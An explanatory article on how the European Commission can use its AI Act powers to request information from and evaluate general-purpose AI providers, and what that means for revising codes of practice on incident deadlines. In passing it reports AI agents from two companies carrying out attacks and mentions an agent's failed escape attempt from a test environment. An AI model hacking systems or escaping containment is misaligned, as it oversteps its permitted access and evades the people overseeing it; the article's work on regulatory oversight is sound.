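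The European Commission can also check the answers. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the implementing regulation, it may request access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure the model runs on. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. To judge whether an expert is independent, it looks at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

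The AI Office can't investigate everything at once. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the Commission has since added 38 people. The Commission also opened a confidential channel through which whistleblowers could tell officials about incidents that a company had left out of its answers.

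### What the August 2026 requests changed

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic show how regulators can use voluntary and compulsory methods in sequence. Both companies told officials privately about their agents' attacks before making them public. At the end of July, one official said the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

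The companies then handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews reported that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, though Constantin, who summarised the report, noted that her publication had not verified it. If the report is accurate, officials got an early account of what had happened through voluntary cooperation, but not enough detail to judge it.

The Commission used both formal requests and informal contact. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August questions had not gone to every provider because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them. A company that knows a binding request may follow has good reason to answer informal questions properly, so the power to make such requests could improve voluntary answers even when officials don't use it.

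Requests can also reach companies that would never attend a workshop. In October, Virkkunen said several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). A drafter who relied on the code's signatories for facts would know little about how other companies handle incidents.

These powers also weaken the argument that drafters need extra workshops with providers to get technical detail, because the Commission will already have some of that detail when the general-purpose code comes up for revision. If it still gives providers several more meetings than anyone else, outsiders will have better reason to think that it wants providers to sign the code.

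### What a drafter would still have to ask

Article 91 lets the Commission demand information to assess a provider's compliance, but it does not mention drafting codes. An official could ask for incident records to check whether a company had met its existing duty to report, and would also learn how long its investigations took. Judging from the article's wording, a request made only to choose a future deadline would probably fall outside it. The article also has no rule on whether officials may reuse the answers when they revise a code.

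The power also covers only providers of general-purpose models. Security firms, university researchers and operators of websites that agents have attacked can refuse to answer, so the drafter still has to consult them. They may be willing to help, but they need a clear question, enough time and sometimes payment.

Companies may also dispute whether the Commission can demand records of incidents that stayed inside a test environment. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. Records of near misses would still be very useful to a drafter, because a company that took nine days to notice an agent's failed escape attempt might take just as long to notice a successful one. The drafter may have to ask for these records as a favour and keep them confidential.

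A company that answers under threat of a fine will also tend to answer only what officials asked. Its lawyers will make sure the dates are right, but they have no reason to add that the question missed the main problem, which an engineer might mention in a relaxed conversation. Article 91 lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending it a request for information, which could help officials find out what records exist and which questions are worth asking.

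Compulsory powers do even less to build support. Officials could order a company to reveal how long its last ten investigations took, but they would still have to ask whether it would sign a code with a three-day deadline, and the company could still bluff. A company that has just received a demand with a warning about fines may also be less willing to cooperate in the way Mätzler described.

Torchio and Goodger expect the next review of the general-purpose code by 2027. It will be the first in which the Commission can compare what companies say about incident deadlines with records it has obtained by law. If a company asks for ten days but its records show that it usually confirms incidents in two, officials can ask why it needs the other eight. The company may have a good reason, such as the time it takes to warn customers, and the drafter should hear it before deciding.
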